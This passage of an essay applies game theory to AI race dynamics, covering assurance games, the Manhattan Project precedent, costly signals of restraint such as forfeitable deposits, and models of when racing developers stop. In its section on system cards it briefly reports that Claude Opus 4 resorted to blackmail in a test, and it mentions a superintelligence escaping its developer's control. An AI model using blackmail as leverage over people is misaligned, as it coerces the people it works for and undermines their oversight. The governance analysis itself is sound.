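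- The rival doesn't understand what is at stake, in which case it isn't racing.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely at that scale.
- The rival thinks it can still win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

They also argue that an advantage over every other army and AI system would require extremely fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even a state that kept control would have given a few people enough power to overthrow its democracy.

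They conclude from this that states are in a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. In their example, both sides get 10 by cooperating and 1 by racing, a lone racer gets 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then better if the chance that the other side cooperates is above 11%. That threshold seems too low. They also say that being at an adversary's mercy is a worst case for a state, yet the lone cooperator's 0 is only slightly below the 1 for mutual racing. If the lone cooperator got −20, the threshold would be 72%. Mutual racing is dangerous too, and if it were also changed, to −10, the threshold would fall to 56%. So the argument makes an assurance game plausible, but a state that doubts its rival will cooperate might still race.

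*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a pause serves a state's own interest if the state fears an uncontrolled system enough compared with what it would gain by winning. The essay acknowledges that current investment suggests the major powers don't yet see a pause as in their interest, and that distrust could prevent one even if they did.

Less of this applies to companies, since no AI company is likely to bomb a competitor's data centre and none can expect to conquer the others. But the point about speed still applies. A developer may say it can't come second because the winner's AI will rapidly improve itself. If that's true, the developer would also have the least time to check its own system.

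### The Manhattan Project

Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 an official US commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The original project began partly on the claim that the US had to match a rival. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and some of them saw this as the only good reason to build one.

In 1942 Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb for use in the war. The Allies didn't know this, so it was reasonable for them to keep working on their own. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was far from producing a weapon. The detection lag, the time between a rival's change of course and others learning of it, was more than two years.

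Even then, the project didn't stop. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States tested its first bomb in July, and it dropped two on Japan in August.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat went to work on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned theirs, he asked to leave, and he returned to Britain that December. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

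Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this account four decades later, and Groves's remark was not a statement of government policy. But if Rotblat remembered it correctly, at least one important person already had a different reason for the project before the original reason stopped applying.

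The original fear may still have been sincere. The war with Japan was a new and serious reason to continue, and someone could have honestly supported both starting the project and continuing it. But people can continue a project for other reasons after starting it to match a rival, so those who believed the original claim can't assume that the work will end when the rival drops out. An AI company could also have other reasons to continue, because by the time it learned that its rival had stopped, it would have customers, data centres and thousands of employees whose jobs depended on the next model.

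The argument for racing is also harder to defend for AI than for the bomb. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points out that the bomb mainly endangered its target and that its builders understood how it worked. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its developer too. Being first might therefore not protect the developer in the way that building the bomb first could protect a country, since the developer might just be the first to lose control.

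### Behaviour that separates the types

Eager and reluctant racers behave alike when they are behind, so a developer's behavior is better evidence of which kind it is when it has a small lead. A reluctant racer has reason to use some of that lead for longer tests or a later release, while an eager one will try to extend it. Behavior is weaker evidence when the lead is large, because even a reluctant racer may then lose by slowing down at once, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A delay is also poor evidence of reluctance if the developer was short of chips or had a model that wasn't ready, because it would have waited anyway.

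A developer also gives evidence that it is reluctant to race when it offers terms specific enough for a rival to accept. Such an offer would name the work each side would stop, for how long, and how each would check on the other (itself a technical problem). A developer that wants to race would have to stop if the rival accepted, so it has reason to keep its offer vague or include a condition that no rival could accept. Lobbying can also be evidence. Amodei has called for tighter export controls, which slow Chinese developers but don't limit Anthropic's own training. A developer eager to race would want those controls too, so supporting them is weak evidence of reluctance. Supporting a rule that would bind the developer itself while it is ahead is stronger evidence.

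Finally, a developer can name the condition that would end its racing, as Rotblat in effect did when he joined a project to deter a German bomb. The condition has to be one that outsiders can observe and that could actually happen. Outsiders can't observe "when it is safe", and "when every country agrees" probably couldn't happen. Anthropic went some way towards naming a condition in 2026, when it changed its policy so that a pause would depend partly on how far ahead it was.

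At Davos, Amodei named another condition for slowing down when he said that he and Hassabis could work out the rest if the United States stopped selling chips to its adversaries. He took little risk in saying so, because the decision belongs to the US government. But if the sales did stop, outsiders could measure how long the two companies took to slow down.

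## Costly signals of restraint and of resolve

In the invented figures above, few eager racers made a costly offer to stop if a rival stopped too. But an eager racer would make one if it gained more from its rival's trust than it lost by making the offer.

### When a cost separates the types

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used a model of the job market to work out when a cost reveals something about the person who bears it. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit of it costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker 0.5.

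Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who studies nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. An unproductive worker who studies nets only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he takes the lower wage. Employers' guess about who is productive is therefore right. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the types reveal themselves by acting differently. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, so their actions don't reveal which is which. According to the encyclopedia article *Signalling (economics)*, the critical assumption is that signalling costs are lower for more productive workers.

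The same condition applies to a developer that promises to hold back. An act separates honest developers from dishonest ones if it costs the honest ones less than they gain from their rival's trust, and costs the dishonest ones more than they would gain from it. In Spence's example, every worker gains 1 from passing as productive, so only the costs differ. Dishonest developers, however, may gain more than honest ones from being believed.

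### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists applied Spence's idea to threats between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. A leader can sink costs by spending resources now, for example to mobilize troops. He can also tie his hands by ensuring that he will suffer if he backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish him for abandoning.

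Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these methods differ in two respects, namely when the signaller pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. That makes four combinations, and Quek named the two that Fearon had left out installment costs and reducible costs. An AI company promising not to start a certain kind of training run could use any of them:

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example |
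|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | It spends $100 million on an outside review of its safety work |
| Installment | Later | No | It signs a five-year contract for outside monitoring that it can't cancel |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | It signs a contract to pay its rival $1 billion if it starts the run |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | It deposits $1 billion with a third party |

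Real acts often combine these kinds of signal. In Quek's example, a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost and the maintenance is an installment cost. But if the country can easily close the base next year, the later payments are only a promise, and it may need to tie its hands to make that promise believable. This is why the monitoring contract in the table has no cancellation clause.

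Quek's own examples of reducible costs show resolve, the willingness to bear costs to carry out a threat. A state that builds bomb shelters spends money up front and recovers some of it only if it fights, because the shelters make war less costly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that the United States had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties, one of the last reports Khrushchev received before he proposed a settlement.

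Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only at 10, but reducible costs did so even at 2. The participants were judging a short story about unnamed countries, so the results are weak evidence of how a chief executive would judge a rival's promise. In an earlier experiment of Quek's, people with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but their opponents gave way just as often without it as with it.

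### Why an aggressive developer copies a sunk cost

A developer can signal that it will stay in a race by ordering chips years in advance. The order is a good investment only if the developer keeps racing, so a developer that planned to drop out would be unlikely to place it. Restraint, the willingness to forgo an advantage, is harder to signal this way.

Patell and Guest (2026) explain why in *Demonstrating Restraint*, using a model in which the United States is about to get AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. An adversary can't tell whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. The United States sends a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to attack before it is too late. If the adversary waits, the United States decides whether to use its advantage. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because it gets both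 peace now and domination later. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept.

Much of this carries over to companies. Suppose a developer that keeps its word gains 5 from its rival's trust, while one that later breaks its word gains 8 because it races while the rival slows down. Without that trust, either developer gains 0.

| What the developer does after winning trust | No cost | Sunk cost of 4 | Deposit of 4, forfeited on breach |
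|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its word | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Breaks its word | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The sunk cost lowers both payoffs equally, so breaking the promise still yields 3 more than keeping it. Raising the sunk cost to 6 would make things worse, because an honest developer would lose 1 by paying it and would refuse, while a dishonest one would still gain 2. An installment cost has the same defect as a sunk cost, because the developer pays it whether or not it keeps its promise.

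With the deposit, the developer now does better by keeping its word (5) than by breaking it (4), so even a developer that cares only about its own advantage will hold back. In Patell and Guest's model, tied-hands and reducible costs likewise keep both types restrained if the cost is at least as large as the aggressive type's gain from breaking its word, which is 3 in the example.

Honest and dishonest developers would both pay the deposit and keep their word, so it does not reveal a developer's type. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment, which tying hands achieves, and signalling, which sinking costs achieves. The deposit is a commitment, so a rival that believes in it needs to know only that the developer would lose more than it gained from a breach, not what the developer really wants.

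A deposit can reveal a developer's type if an eager racer dislikes holding back enough. Suppose an eager racer values keeping its word at −1 because it is afraid of being overtaken. With a deposit of 4, it would make the promise, break it and get 4. With a deposit of 9, it would get −1 whether it kept the promise or broke it, so it would refuse to make the promise. An honest developer would accept the same terms and get 5, so a rival could learn something about a developer's type from its refusal.

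The assumption that a cheater gains more from trust than an honest developer does is plausible for the states in Patell and Guest's model, but it may not hold for every pair of AI companies. In the model, a restrained state gains only by avoiding a war. A developer that fears a shared catastrophe also benefits from a lower risk of disaster when its rival slows down. If trust were worth 8 to this developer and only 5 to a cheater, a sunk cost of 6 would distinguish them, because only the developer would pay it. But a rival can't observe these values, so it would need to know a lot about the developer to interpret the payment.

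A deposit also works only if the developer expects to lose it by cheating. If an outsider has only a 50% chance of discovering and proving a breach, a deposit of 4 lowers the expected payoff from cheating from 8 to 6, which is still better than the 5 from keeping the promise. To deter cheating, the deposit would have to be larger than 6, or the chance of losing it higher than 75%. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims of safe conduct. Such payments could make a modest deposit more effective.

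### When power or intentions change

Patell and Guest describe two problems that make promises about powerful AI especially hard to believe. One is the power-shift problem, in which a signal has to work even after its sender has become much stronger. If an AI breakthrough raised the developer's payoff for breaking its word from 8 to 50, while the payoff for keeping it stayed at 5, the deposit would have to exceed 45. A sum that looks enormous today might matter little to a company whose AI was about to transform the economy.

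Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state can signal resolve more credibly than restraint. Its threats are believable because it will be even more willing to fight once it is stronger, but its cooperation is less convincing because a hostile state would also cooperate while it was weak. Similarly, a developer's support for limits while it is behind is weak evidence that it would still support them if it took the lead.

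Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, where an independent third party holds them until the country has met its obligations. If the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then. The United States could instead keep many chips in another jurisdiction indefinitely and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. A state with powerful AI might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the adversary at the same time.

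AI companies already rent many of their chips, so a developer could sign a contract that lets the chips' owner cut off access if the developer breaks its commitment. The owner might look for a reason not to, because it would lose a large customer. But a company is much less likely than a dominant state to outgrow courts, suppliers and customers, so penalties that would soon become meaningless for Patell and Guest's state may bind a company for longer.

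The type-shift problem is that the sender's intentions can change. In the model, an adversary that thinks a restrained state may turn aggressive will wait only if the probability of that change, multiplied by the loss it would suffer as a result, is no greater than its loss from attacking now. If it would lose 2 by attacking and 20 by being dominated, it will tolerate a probability of at most 10%. A company's intentions can change with a new chief executive, a takeover or a stock-market listing.

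Outsiders may disagree about whether a developer's intentions have changed at all. When Anthropic amended its safety pledge in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. On her account, the company's intentions had not changed, and the earlier pledge had misrepresented them.

Changing intentions mainly undermine signals that reveal what a developer wants now, such as appointing cautious executives. Patell and Guest say that they can also undermine tied hands, which are commitments that carry a penalty for breaking them. But under the payoffs they assume, a penalty that outweighs an aggressive state's gain will also restrain a state that turns aggressive later. The penalty fails only if it was too small from the start or if the new leaders want the prize more than anyone had allowed for. This is a strong argument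 for relying on a deposit that a developer would forfeit rather than on its leaders' backgrounds.

Public promises are a weaker way to tie hands. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or did not punish them at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that suggests fear of a bad reputation can make assurances credible. Investors who profited from a company's broken promise would probably not punish the company, though employees who had joined because of the promise might leave.

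Yoder adds that even honest states hesitate to signal restraint, because the available signals often leave them more vulnerable. Disarming to reassure one rival, for example, may expose a state to another. A developer that slows down to reassure one competitor may likewise lose customers to another. If honest developers therefore send only signals that require little sacrifice, dishonest ones can easily copy those signals.

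Patell and Guest also consider removing the option to break a promise, for example by building AI systems that can't help with an attack. An adversary would have to believe both that the known systems were limited and that there were no secret ones. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse such requests reliably, and a limited system might still help build an unlimited successor.

### Several readings of one act

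*Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, was probably the first paper to apply the four kinds of cost systematically to AI companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* had applied signalling theory to AI development in May 2023, but it drew on evolutionary game theory.

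CSET gives examples of each kind for companies and governments:

- **Tied hands:** public commitments to test AI models
- **Sunk costs:** large investments in testing facilities
- **Installment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems and tools to account for the chips in data centres
- **Reducible costs:** investments in models that people can interpret more easily

These acts may show that a company takes safety seriously, but most of them wouldn't bind it to a promise it made to a rival. A company that planned to break its word could use its testing facilities and sell its interpretable models just as well as an honest one. Interpretability research would work like the deposit in the example only if the company lost the benefits when it broke its promise.

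In the report's case study of how companies develop and release language models, Imbrie and colleagues treat Anthropic's early delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost and as evidence that the company was willing to avoid frantic corner-cutting. The delay may well have been costly, but a company can have several reasons to withhold a model.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release in April 2026. TPI Media Group reported both alarm and scepticism, and noted that awe at the technology was good for Anthropic's business and for a possible stock-market listing. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* described a debate over whether the reason was danger or a shortage of computing power. A company could withhold a model for all three reasons: danger, commercial benefit and limited computing power.

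A developer's reason for withholding a model affects how much the decision costs, and so how much it reveals. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month if its developer could serve every customer. A developer with enough chips to do so gives up $100 million by withholding the model for a month. A developer with chips for only a fifth of the customers gives up $20 million. If the publicity from appearing cautious is worth $30 million to the second developer, withholding the model leaves it $10 million better off.

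Later events sometimes help to distinguish these readings. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation rose after its warnings and that it released the model two months later with some guardrails added. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the model had ever been too dangerous to release. But a cautious developer would also add safeguards and then release the model. Marcus also mentions that customers had begun to limit their spending on AI, which would have eased any shortage of chips. The release would have been better evidence of caution if Anthropic had named the safeguards it was waiting for in advance and outsiders had confirmed that they worked.

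Yoder considers this kind of ambiguity a bigger problem for restraint than for resolve. A state that makes a threat wants others to know exactly which issue it cares about, so that they will concede on it, whereas a state that wants to seem harmless benefits when others misread its motives. Others therefore have more reason to doubt what a seemingly harmless state's conduct seems to show.

Saying that a model is too dangerous to release can also reveal to rivals that such a model is possible, which its developer would rather hide. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-derived weapons could similarly suggest that such weapons were close and so speed up the competition.

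Companies also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) suggested that the attention this drew could make other companies less open, to avoid a similar backlash. The month before, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. The technology site LeiTech, by contrast, asked whether safety reports had become a marketing tactic. If the backlash is greater than the marketing benefit, the most candid company loses the most. Brundage suggests requiring companies to share certain information, so that none takes a commercial risk by being the only one to share it. Publishing would then be weaker evidence of a company's character,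 but outsiders would still learn what was in the reports.

### A threat and a promise at once

A developer that offers to slow down if its rival does is making both a promise and a threat. Keeping the promise takes restraint, because the developer must not pull ahead after the rival has slowed, and carrying out the threat takes resolve, because it must start racing again if the rival cheats. Yoder takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, "stop or I'll shoot", which works only if the other person also believes "and if you do I won't", since someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

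Suppose that developer B has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section and moves first, and that developer A can see B's choice and respond to it. B's choice then depends on how likely it thinks A is to carry out each half of the offer:

| Chance that A slows if B slows | Chance that A races if B races | B's expected payoff from slowing | B's expected payoff from racing | B's choice |
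|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2.7 | 1.3 | Slow |
| 90% | 30% | 2.7 | 3.1 | Race |
| 30% | 90% | 0.9 | 1.3 | Race |
| 30% | 30% | 0.9 | 3.1 | Race |

B slows only if the two chances add up to more than 133%, so A can't make up for a complete lack of resolve with perfect restraint, or the reverse. With the payoffs of the assurance game, B would slow even in the second row, where it would get 3.6 from slowing and 2.4 from racing. A reluctant racer mainly needs to know that A won't exploit it if it slows, while an eager one also needs to expect A to respond if it races.

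Acts that show resolve can undermine restraint. A developer that keeps idle chips and a prepared training run can respond quickly to a rival's breach, but it can also race ahead quickly itself. If it sells the chips and reassigns the training team, it looks less dangerous but less able to carry out its threat to respond.

A deposit avoids the conflict only if its terms distinguish between racing first and racing in response. Suppose that A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma too, and that it alone makes a deposit, of 2:

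| Terms of A's deposit | A's best reply if B slows | A's best reply if B races |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | Race (4 against 3) | Race (1 against 0) |
| A loses it only by racing while B slows | Slow (3 against 2) | Race (1 against 0) |
| A loses it by racing at any time | Slow (3 against 2) | Slow (0 against −1) |

If A loses its deposit by racing at any time, B knows that A will slow whatever happens, so B races and gets 4. Under the narrower terms, A's best reply is to match B, so B gets 3 by slowing and only 1 by racing. The government penalty in the first section could cover all racing because it applied to both developers, but a developer that binds only itself must stay free to respond if the other races.

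A third party could hold the idle chips on similar terms and release them to A only after B had broken the agreement, so that A could use them to answer a breach but not to commit one. Patell and Guest discuss a military version called an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. They point out that each side has a reason to deceive such a system. A might fake a breach by B to unlock the chips, and B might hide a real one to keep them locked.

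Patell and Guest expect simple conditions to be harder to fake than complicated ones. A weapon that shuts down outside a certain area only has to detect where it is, not whether a war has begun. For the chips, the third party could more easily check whether B had exceeded an agreed amount of computing power than whether B had "started racing". But B could still race in ways the limit didn't cover, for example by finding better algorithms.

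## Reputation and the fear of a rival that never stops

Even if a developer has made no deposit, its rivals can use its record to guess what it will do next. If it has kept racing despite every earlier warning, they may expect it to keep racing after the next one. In the early 1980s, economists started from a puzzle about shops and worked out when such a reputation is worth having.

### The chain-store paradox

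The German economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and the chain then either shares the market or starts a price war. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs in the version by Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, are:

| What happens in a town | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
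|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor opens, chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor opens, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Selten showed that if the players are perfectly rational, the chain won't fight the first few newcomers to scare off the rest, although common sense suggests it should. In the last town the chain has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market, and the competitor opens a shop. In the second-last town a fight can't change what will happen in the last, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Even a competitor that had watched the chain fight every earlier newcomer would expect it to share.

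The argument requires everyone to be certain of the chain's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson drop this assumption and let competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it likes fighting and always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because sharing the market once would prove it was ordinary, and every later competitor would open a shop.

Suppose the chance that the chain is strong is 10%. With these payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks this chance is above (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left. With four towns left the threshold is 6.25%, so the competitor stays out. With three left it is 12.5%, so the competitor opens a shop, and an ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3. The competitor faces a fight 40% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) and expects to gain 0.1. If the chain fights, the chance that it is strong rises to 0.1/0.4,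 or 25%.

A much smaller doubt is enough if there are many towns. If competitors see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong, they stay out as long as at least ten towns are left. In a game with 100 towns, the first 91 competitors would stay out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result when competitors have a different doubt about the chain. In their model the chain certainly loses money by fighting, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that IBM responded aggressively to makers of compatible equipment partly because it feared that a mild response would attract more of them. They also think that price wars over Folger's coffee may have helped keep its owner, Procter & Gamble, out of New York City.

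Kreps and Wilson admit that they chose a setting in which one lapse destroys a reputation, which makes the reputation more valuable. They also suspect that a theorist could derive almost any behaviour by choosing the right small doubt. Their result shows that a little doubt can matter a great deal, but someone applying it to AI developers therefore has to find out what those developers actually fear about one another.

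### When both sides have a name to protect

A leading AI developer faces the same few rivals repeatedly, and those rivals have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson's second model is closer to this situation. In it, the chain repeatedly meets a single competitor, which may also be strong, meaning that it profits from opening a shop even during a price war. An ordinary player on either side may pretend to be strong, and Kreps and Wilson compare the result to a game of chicken. At each point, an ordinary player usually holds on a little longer but occasionally gives in.

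With the payoffs above and continuous play, the two sides are evenly matched if the chain has a 4% chance of being strong and the competitor a 20% chance. The chain needs less of a reputation because it gains more from winning, relative to what it loses by fighting. An ordinary player on either side then expects a total payoff of zero, because its expected losses from fighting equal its expected gains from winning. If both are in fact strong, the uncertainty lasts until 96% of the time has passed.

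If the competitor has only a 10% chance of being strong, an ordinary competitor gives in at the start with 56% probability. An ordinary chain can then expect half of what it would earn if nobody ever opposed it. A reputation for toughness is valuable when it exceeds the rival's, but if both players build one, they may just prolong the fight.

### Racing until it is time to stop

In the chain-store game, one side wins when the other gives in, but in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can both gain if both stop. The firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and neither can restart, unlike the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which can pause.

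As in the pacing model, each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The risk of disaster again depends only on how far the more advanced firm has progressed, but here it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to go on. In a very short time *dt*, continuing raises its profit by a proportion *G* × *dt*, where *G* is the growth rate of profit from its own progress. There is also a probability *λ* × *dt* that it loses everything, where *λ* is the hazard. The firm should therefore stop once *G* no longer exceeds *λ*.

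The upper bound on the frontier is the first point at which each of two level firms would prefer to stop if it saw the other stop. Either firm can therefore stop there without being left behind, so the technology does not advance past that point in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh add that the argument works for more than two firms, since the last firm still running would stop, the second-last knows this and would stop too, and so on.

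For example, let a firm's own progress raise its profit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lower it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.4. By the paper's formulas, both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, after 4.0 units of time, and the chance of a disaster by then is 63%.

If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would take into account the harm they do to each other. Advancing together raises each firm's profit at a rate of only 0.25, so they would stop after 2.3 units, with a 31% chance of disaster. Perfect transparency ends the race in this example, but the race is twice as dangerous as the firms would like. Each firm weighs its next step as if its rival would stay where it is, so Fudenberg and Koh compare it to a firm that keeps mistakenly believing its rival is about to stop.

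The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist, here a firm whose rival never got started, would stop. In the model, a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own next step, so the last firm running has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two bounds coincide in the example above, but they are 0.51 and 0.59 in another of the paper's examples, where firms compete on production costs.

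The bounds are further apart when firms compete for shares of a growing market. With one set of the paper's numbers, they are 1.9 and 3.5. If market shares respond twice as strongly to a lead, the upper bound rises to 4.7.

Two firms can't plan to stop together before reaching the upper bound, because either would gain by going a little further once the other had stopped for good. They either stop at different times before reaching the bound or stop together when they reach it.

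### Slow news and fast news

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The news is conclusive, but a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing. News arrives at rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. A firm that has stopped is at a disadvantage during this lag, because its rival is getting ahead and the danger continues.

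In their main example, a firm's own progress and its rival's progress have the same effects on profit as before. The hazard is always 1 and the discount rate is 0.1, so with instant detection both firms would stop immediately. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets:

- 10 if both stop at once
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

Stopping first is worth 3.24 if the average detection lag is 2 and 1.07 if it is 20. The break-even lag is 15. With a longer lag, racing forever is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by stopping first, and disaster is certain if both race forever. Other equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so slow detection doesn't guarantee disaster.

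A lag of 15 is very long here, since a disaster comes after one unit of time on average. The news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but that is enough because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. With a discount rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the longest tolerable lag falls to 1.5.

Even when detection is fast, each firm would prefer to stop second, because it can build a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. This advantage shrinks as the detection lag gets shorter. In the example, a firm gains about 7.5 times the lag by stopping second rather than first, and loses about 7.5 for each unit of time that both keep racing. A firm that holds out for much longer than the lag therefore loses more than it could gain by stopping second.

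This is why the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ω. Fudenberg and Koh's general guarantee is conservative, and in this example it limits the expected overshoot to 0.18 when the lag is 0.01 and to 0.08 when the lag is 0.005. The guarantee requires a bounded hazard and a rival whose progress never stops doing harm.

### Three zones of trust

The results so far assume that each firm knows the other would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh then add a "crazy" type of firm that never stops, a version of Kreps and Wilson's strong chain. An AI developer could behave this way without being irrational, for example if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

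Two ordinary firms can stop in two ways. They can stop at the same agreed moment, without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Each way requires a minimum of trust, meaning the probability a firm gives to its rival being ordinary. The paper's formulas give these minimums for the same example:

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What can happen if trust is 8.3% |
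|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Both race forever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both race forever |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | One can stop first and the other follow |

With a lag of 2, there are three zones:

- **Low trust (below 8.7%).** Every equilibrium ends in disaster, because no firm ever stops.
- **Medium trust (8.7% to 17.4%).** The firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
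- **High trust (above 17.4%).** Stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise keep racing. At a trust of 50%, two ordinary firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%.

The last column of the table shows that better detection can eliminate early stopping, and that further improvement can restore it. When news is slow, a firm that breaks an agreement to stop together must race for a long time before it confirms that its rival has stopped. Faster news shortens this wait and makes it more attractive, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Still faster news makes it safe enough to stop first, because an ordinary rival will soon find out and follow.

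The recovery is weak at first. With a lag of 0.5 and trust of 8.3%, the paper's limit still allows about a 90% chance that two ordinary firms never stop. A regulator that slightly improved detection might therefore do harm if the firms had been relying on an agreed date.

The trust levels in the table are low because racing is nearly worthless in this example. With a lag of 1, the firms would need at least 58% trust to stop at all if the hazard were 0.6 and the discount rate 0.3, compared with 11% in the table. Even high trust can't protect ordinary firms from a rival that really is unbending. If each of two firms has a 10% chance of never stopping, there is a 19% chance that at least one never will, and in the model a single firm that never stops makes disaster certain.

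The assumption that stopping ends the danger matters at least as much. If dangerous technology stays dangerous after development stops, stopping protects a firm only from the additional risk of going further. The hazard term on the right-hand side of the stopping rule becomes *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard *λ* is rising and *r* is the discount rate. Firms already facing severe risk have less reason to avoid more of it, because they expect a short future even if they stop. In the first example, this term never exceeds 0.4, while a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, so no firm would ever stop.

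Fudenberg and Koh point to two more limits. If a second firm near the frontier adds to the risk, continuing becomes safer for the other firm once the second leaves, so the remaining firm may race for longer. If firms can restart, threats to resume could sustain racing beyond the upper bound or persuade firms to stop before it.

### Whether states learn from one another's conduct

All of this assumes that players learn from what others have done. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether states do. Thomas Schelling considered a state's reputation for standing firm one of the few things worth fighting over. Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press argued that power and interests explain crises much better than reputation does. Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted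 what opponents would do based on whether those opponents had backed down before.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation*, call the contrast between reputation and interests misleading, because observers use a state's past actions to judge its interests. If a state gives up an island without a fight, others may conclude that it cares little about islands. A historian could then find documents that mention only the state's interests, although its reputation had shaped how others judged them.

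Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also argue, in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, that sceptics have looked for reputation in a biased way. This could happen in the chain-store game with 100 towns, where the first 91 competitors stay out and fights can occur only near the end, when the chain's reputation is failing. Someone who studied only the fights would conclude that reputation deters nobody.

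Evidence from outside crises gives more support to the idea that reputation matters. Governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges, and War on the Rocks reports that states that keep their alliance commitments get better terms from later partners. But weakness could explain the finding about separatists, since it may lead a government to make concessions and also attract the next challenge.

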